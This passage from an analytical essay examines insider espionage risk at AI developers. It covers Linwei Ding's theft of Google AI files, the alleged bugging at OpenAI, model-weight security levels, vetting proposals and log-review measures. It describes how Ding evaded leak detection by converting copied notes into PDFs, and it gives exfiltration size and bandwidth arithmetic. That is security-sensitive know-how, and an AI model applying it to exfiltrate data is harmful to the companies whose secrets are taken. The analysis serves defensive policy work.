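False alarms also affect people other than the suspect. An engineer born in China who gets a strange invitation from an aviation institute there is often the best witness investigators could have. If he expects that reporting it will make him a suspect, he has a good reason to delete it and say nothing. Companies rely on employees like him for their suspicious contact reports, and critics of profiling fear that it deprives the government of their help. The loss is hard to measure because nobody records the reports people decide not to make.

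Profiling can also make polygraph results less reliable. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or know that others think them guilty. An examiner who tests an engineer because of his birthplace could therefore mistake his fear of being suspected for a sign of guilt.

Broad restrictions add further costs. The Cato Institute (2021) compared the costs and benefits of a ban on travel and immigration from China and concluded that the danger from foreign-born spies does not justify one, though it does justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law. Under that approach, officials would judge people individually, on evidence such as a hidden trip, an undisclosed payment or a document the person's job doesn't require.

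## What is known about long-serving staff at AI developers

Chung's house was searched 27 years after his 1979 letter. Most of the leading AI developers are less than 27 years old, so they cannot yet have had a case that long.

| Developer | Year it began | Longest possible service in late 2026 | A 27-year case becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1998 | 28 years | Already possible |
| DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 | 2010 | 16 years | 2037 |
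| OpenAI | 2015 | Almost 11 years | 2042 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 5 years | 2048 |
| xAI | 2023 | 3 years | 2050 |

Few employees come near those limits. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job histories, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people kept leaving OpenAI at that rate, about one hire in seven would remain after ten years and one in 55 after twenty. The real shares would probably be higher, because people tend to become less likely to leave the longer they stay.

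Growth also keeps the average tenure short. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives at least 5,000 staff, and the same calculation for the year before gives about 1,800. If those estimates are roughly right, more than half of Anthropic's staff had been there for about a year or less.

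An engineer who stays only briefly at one company could still spy for many years. If an engineer passed information to the same foreign state from three employers over fifteen years, each employer would have records only of the engineer's time there, as Chenguang Gong's employers did.

At a five-year-old company, the veterans are the founders and the first few dozen hires. They probably received access to nearly everything because nobody else was there to do the work in the early months, and some of them built the systems that now control access. Anthropic's seven founders also control the company through one special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. The people with the widest technical access are a different group, mainly the infrastructure and security engineers who can reach the model weights, the learned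 numbers that make up a trained model.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was at Google. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies, and joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the data centers where Google trains large models. The files he took described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

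He uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a second in 2025 cited more than 1,000. According to the first indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Software that checks for known confidential files leaving a network is unlikely to recognize a new PDF. Aurelio Perez-Lugones, the contractor accused of leaking to a reporter, allegedly used a similar method with screenshots.

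Within weeks of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a Zhisuan document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan onstage at an investment firm's public demonstration day in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026). While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it seem that he was at the office.

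According to the indictment, Google discovered Ding's uploads in stages. Early in December 2023, it noticed that he had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told Google's investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files he held. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned about the Beijing pitch, and only then searched his network history and found the uploads that had started in May 2022.

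The detection lag was about eighteen months, counted to the first questions in December 2023. That is close to the minimum lag for Gowadia and a small fraction of Chung's. The evidence had been in Google's logs from the first day. Google employs highly skilled security engineers, but nobody had a reason to read that engineer's logs until he made a second mistake.

#### Two verdicts and a short sentence

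In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of China. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

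Judge Chhabria's reasoning depended on timing. The counts covered May 2022 to April 2023, and prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended during that period that the Chinese government would benefit. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence about Ding's intentions came from the last months of 2023, when he applied to a government-backed talent program. Prosecutors in Chung's case had letters from Chinese officials that were older than the charged crimes, while those in Ding's case had a founder's sales pitch written after most of the copying.

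On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervision. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. A range that low suggests the court attributed little or no financial loss to him. Gong, whose plea agreement put the loss at $3.5 million, got 46 months.

Ding's appeal is pending, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned the five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require proof before a jury, so the government could act against the companies after failing to prove who the theft was meant to help.

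### Charges and claims since

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that he hid a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it on about September 30 and believe he had put it there two days earlier. Video from the building allegedly shows him near the room on several dates, though he had no business in it.

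OpenAI fired him and said it had used its own AI models to help identify him. It found no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Prosecutors say that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, not only from the recorder's two days. They say the files were sorted by date and renamed by subject, with transcripts made by AI. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) also reports prosecutors' claim that he was in frequent contact at the time with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer denies any special or covert ties.

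The October 27 indictment charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or acted for a foreign government, and a judge released him on a $1 million bond. The judge, Alex Tse, said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But a prosecutor said at the same hearing that Alfozan's computer held trade secret material. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on January 20, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

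The other claims concern people who left for a competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get the company's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it described the engineers' actions but very little of OpenAI's own conduct. The judge allowed xAI to amend it.

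OpenAI has since made a similar complaint, alleging that a former employee sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies the allegation and says an internal review found no evidence for it, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). OpenAI also dismissed three researchers over its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and say such dismissals could discourage staff from talking about AI safety.

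Ding had been at Google for about three years when he began copying, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for just over one. Developers most easily catch staff who are leaving, because a resignation gives them a reason to check. An engineer who passes on information and stays gives them no such reason, so the lack of a known long-running case at these companies is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Which insiders the promises leave out

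AI developers' promises about protecting model weights from theft are mostly based on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in May 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the fifth can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends that developers keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and run an insider threat program.

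Anthropic used a similar set of levels. When it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, its policy at the time excluded two kinds of insider from the threats it undertook to withstand: employees whom a state had recruited or coerced, and "sophisticated insiders", roughly people with standing access to the systems that process the weights. A veteran infrastructure engineer working for a foreign service would have fallen into both exclusions. Anthropic was open about these exclusions, and they were perhaps realistic for a company then four years old, but they meant it made no commitment to withstand the kind of insider who could do the most damage.

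Anthropic described the danger to investors more plainly in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing mentions insiders with access to the company's systems, people who might get hired under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders might pressure. Disclosing these risks to shareholders does not commit the company to act on them.

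The Security Level 5 Task Force has proposed a standard for RAND's highest security level, with graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites this standard in support of its own scheme.

#### Vetting by the government

The federal government has so far only offered to help AI labs vet their staff. In early June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting."

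A week later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, including those inside the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to The Information, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

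Just Security proposes sorting employees by what they can access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would be asked about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

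The scheme follows the plans that defense contractors use for foreign employees who handle export-controlled data. This is a weakness, because such a plan would not have applied to Chung, who was an American citizen. To catch someone like him, a developer would have to apply the same tiers to employees who are citizens.

California law is another obstacle. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a person must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because no one should hand a counterintelligence assessment to a job candidate. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive part and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would solve the legal problem,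 but the employee couldn't contest the secret file, and the Wen Ho Lee case is a reason to be wary of that.

### The five explanations at an AI developer

**Vetting people without monitoring documents.** AI developers do nearly the opposite. Their logs cover most of what an engineer opens, but few of their staff need a security clearance and no inspectors visit. They lose less by this than it seems, because routine rechecks did not first expose any of the thirteen engineers compared earlier. But it does mean that most of their staff have no government duty to report foreign contacts and travel. A clearance holder who hid involvement with two Chinese companies, as Ding did, would have broken a government rule by hiding it.

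Unclassified secrets went largely unwatched at Boeing because government inspectors were there to check on the classified ones. The same explanation applies fully to government oversight of AI developers, since almost everything they want to protect is unclassified. But an AI developer has a stronger motive than Boeing did to protect its own secrets, because it competes on its training methods, while nobody else was going to build the shuttle that Boeing's drawings described.

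Collecting information to steal still looks like ordinary work, and AI tools have made the two harder to tell apart. According to Mint, Anthropic's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer whose software assistant reads thousands of files in a morning has a very high normal level of activity, so a comparison with his own 2024 habits would be meaningless. But the assistants also leave a new kind of record. Alfozan allegedly spent about a month asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars, and those questions are now evidence. Just Security recommends logging both employees' questions to internal models and the answers, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

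The evidence on colleagues' trust is the thinnest, as there are no surveys of lab staff on whether they would report a long-serving colleague. In the Ding case, an established engineer asked an intern to scan his badge for him. An intern is badly placed to refuse such a request, and no public account describes the intern reporting it. Refusing or reporting a colleague may be harder still at companies where the early staff are also friends, shareholders and managers.

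The rarity of spies is proportionally as much of a problem at an AI developer as among cleared industrial workers, but there would be far fewer false leads to investigate. The one-in-a-hundred error rate that gave 12,000 false leads among those workers would give 50 at a developer with 5,000 staff. A small team could discreetly investigate 50 people in a year, though most likely all of them would be innocent. The share of spies may also be higher than it was among clearance holders, because a foreign state has more reason to target 5,000 people who build frontier models than a million people who mostly handled nothing comparable, but nobody has data on this.

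### Chung's papers as a computer file

If a page holds 3,000 characters of one byte each, Chung's 300,000 pages come to 0.9 gigabytes. American developers do not publish the size of their best models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters (learned numbers). At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 745 times as much as Chung's pages.

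| Secret | Approximate size | Time to upload at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 671 billion parameters | 671 gigabytes | 15 hours |
| Chung's 300,000 pages, as text | 0.9 gigabytes | 72 seconds |
| 2,000 pages, about what prosecutors showed at Ding's trial | 6 megabytes | Half a second |
| Transcript of a one-hour meeting | 54 kilobytes | Instant |
| A method the engineer remembers | Nothing | No upload |

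Chung took documents out in briefcases over decades, or perhaps a few dozen boxes at a time. An employee could now send the same amount of text over a network in little more than a minute, and the transfer would not stand out from video call traffic.

The weights are different because the files are so large. If a developer let no more than one gigabyte a day leave the machines that store them, stealing this model would take 671 days, by which time it would be badly out of date. Storing each number less precisely could halve the file, but the theft would still take most of a year. Anthropic announced early limits of this type on outgoing data in 2025. Such limits only work if nobody can plug in a drive, since a pocket-sized device can hold the whole model. Someone must also approve exceptions, and that person is likely to be a trusted, long-serving employee.

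Under the same limit, all of Chung's pages would leave in a day, and so would the files that Ding took. The limit would not restrict a conversation in a conference room. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, wants tighter scrutiny of foreign staff at AI companies. One can doubt that remedy and still accept her point in Mint's *AI national security threat*: "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information."

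Someone who steals an AI model's weights takes a large risk once, for a model that newer ones will overtake. A long-serving employee who explains every few months which training methods worked and which failed takes a small risk each time, and for a state with its own AI laboratories the explanations may be worth more than the weights. The Nanchang factory asked Chung for something similar in 1985. The limits that developers are best able to enforce protect against theft of the weights.

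### Three measures and what they cost

If a company reviews access at every change of role, an engineer who moves from model training to a product team loses the old permissions unless someone argues for keeping them. This rule is aimed at long-serving staff, who otherwise accumulate access from each job they have held. It would not have stopped Ding, whose files were about the kind of system he worked on. The reviews do little damage to trust, because they concern the job and nobody is accused of anything. They do take time, and people who lose access they occasionally need will ask a colleague to fetch the file, which makes the logs less reliable.

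**Checking logs when someone gives notice.** Checking the logs of every departing employee carries no stigma, but the check has to go back far enough. Ding resigned almost eight months after the last of his main uploads, so a check of the final 90 days would have missed all of them, though it might have found his later uploads. Finding the first would have required logs more than 19 months old, which a company that deletes its records after a year would no longer have.

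Such checks will also turn up innocent copying, such as an employee saving their employment contract, and copying done in the public interest. An employee who takes papers to show a regulator that a model is unsafe leaves the same trace as a thief, and OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers shows how quickly the two can be confused. A developer could reduce the problem by telling staff in advance what it checks and by having someone other than their managers judge why the material was copied.

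Checks made when employees leave cannot catch a spy who stays. To catch one, a developer could review the logs of a randomly chosen tenth of its employees each year. If a review recognized theft half the time, a spy would have a 5 percent chance of being caught each year, and 36 percent of spies would still be undetected after 20 years. Reviewing everyone each year at the same detection rate would leave about one in a million undetected, provided that the reviewers did not keep overlooking the same thing. They probably would keep overlooking it if the thief was methodical and stayed within his own projects.

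Peter Williams was able to oversee his own company's leak inquiry, which is the reason to apply the same rules to executives, security staff and founders as to everyone else. This costs little money, though it hurts some people's pride. It may also build trust, because junior staff are more willing to accept monitoring that covers their boss. But at a company like Anthropic, where four founders can decide ordinary matters, a rule that binds the founders lasts only as long as they want it to, unless an outsider holds the logs.

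All three would do far less harm to hiring than vetting by nationality. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. Another count found that 38 percent of the authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of researchers educated there now work at American institutions. These people can find a new employer within weeks, and some of the offers come from Beijing. A developer that drove them away to remove a very small number of spies would legally hand over far more know-how than any spy could steal.

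Congress may eventually legislate on some of these issues. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects wide bipartisan support for requiring AI developers to secure their model weights, and sees signs of similar support for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. He thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, although none of the cases above involves weights. A bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.
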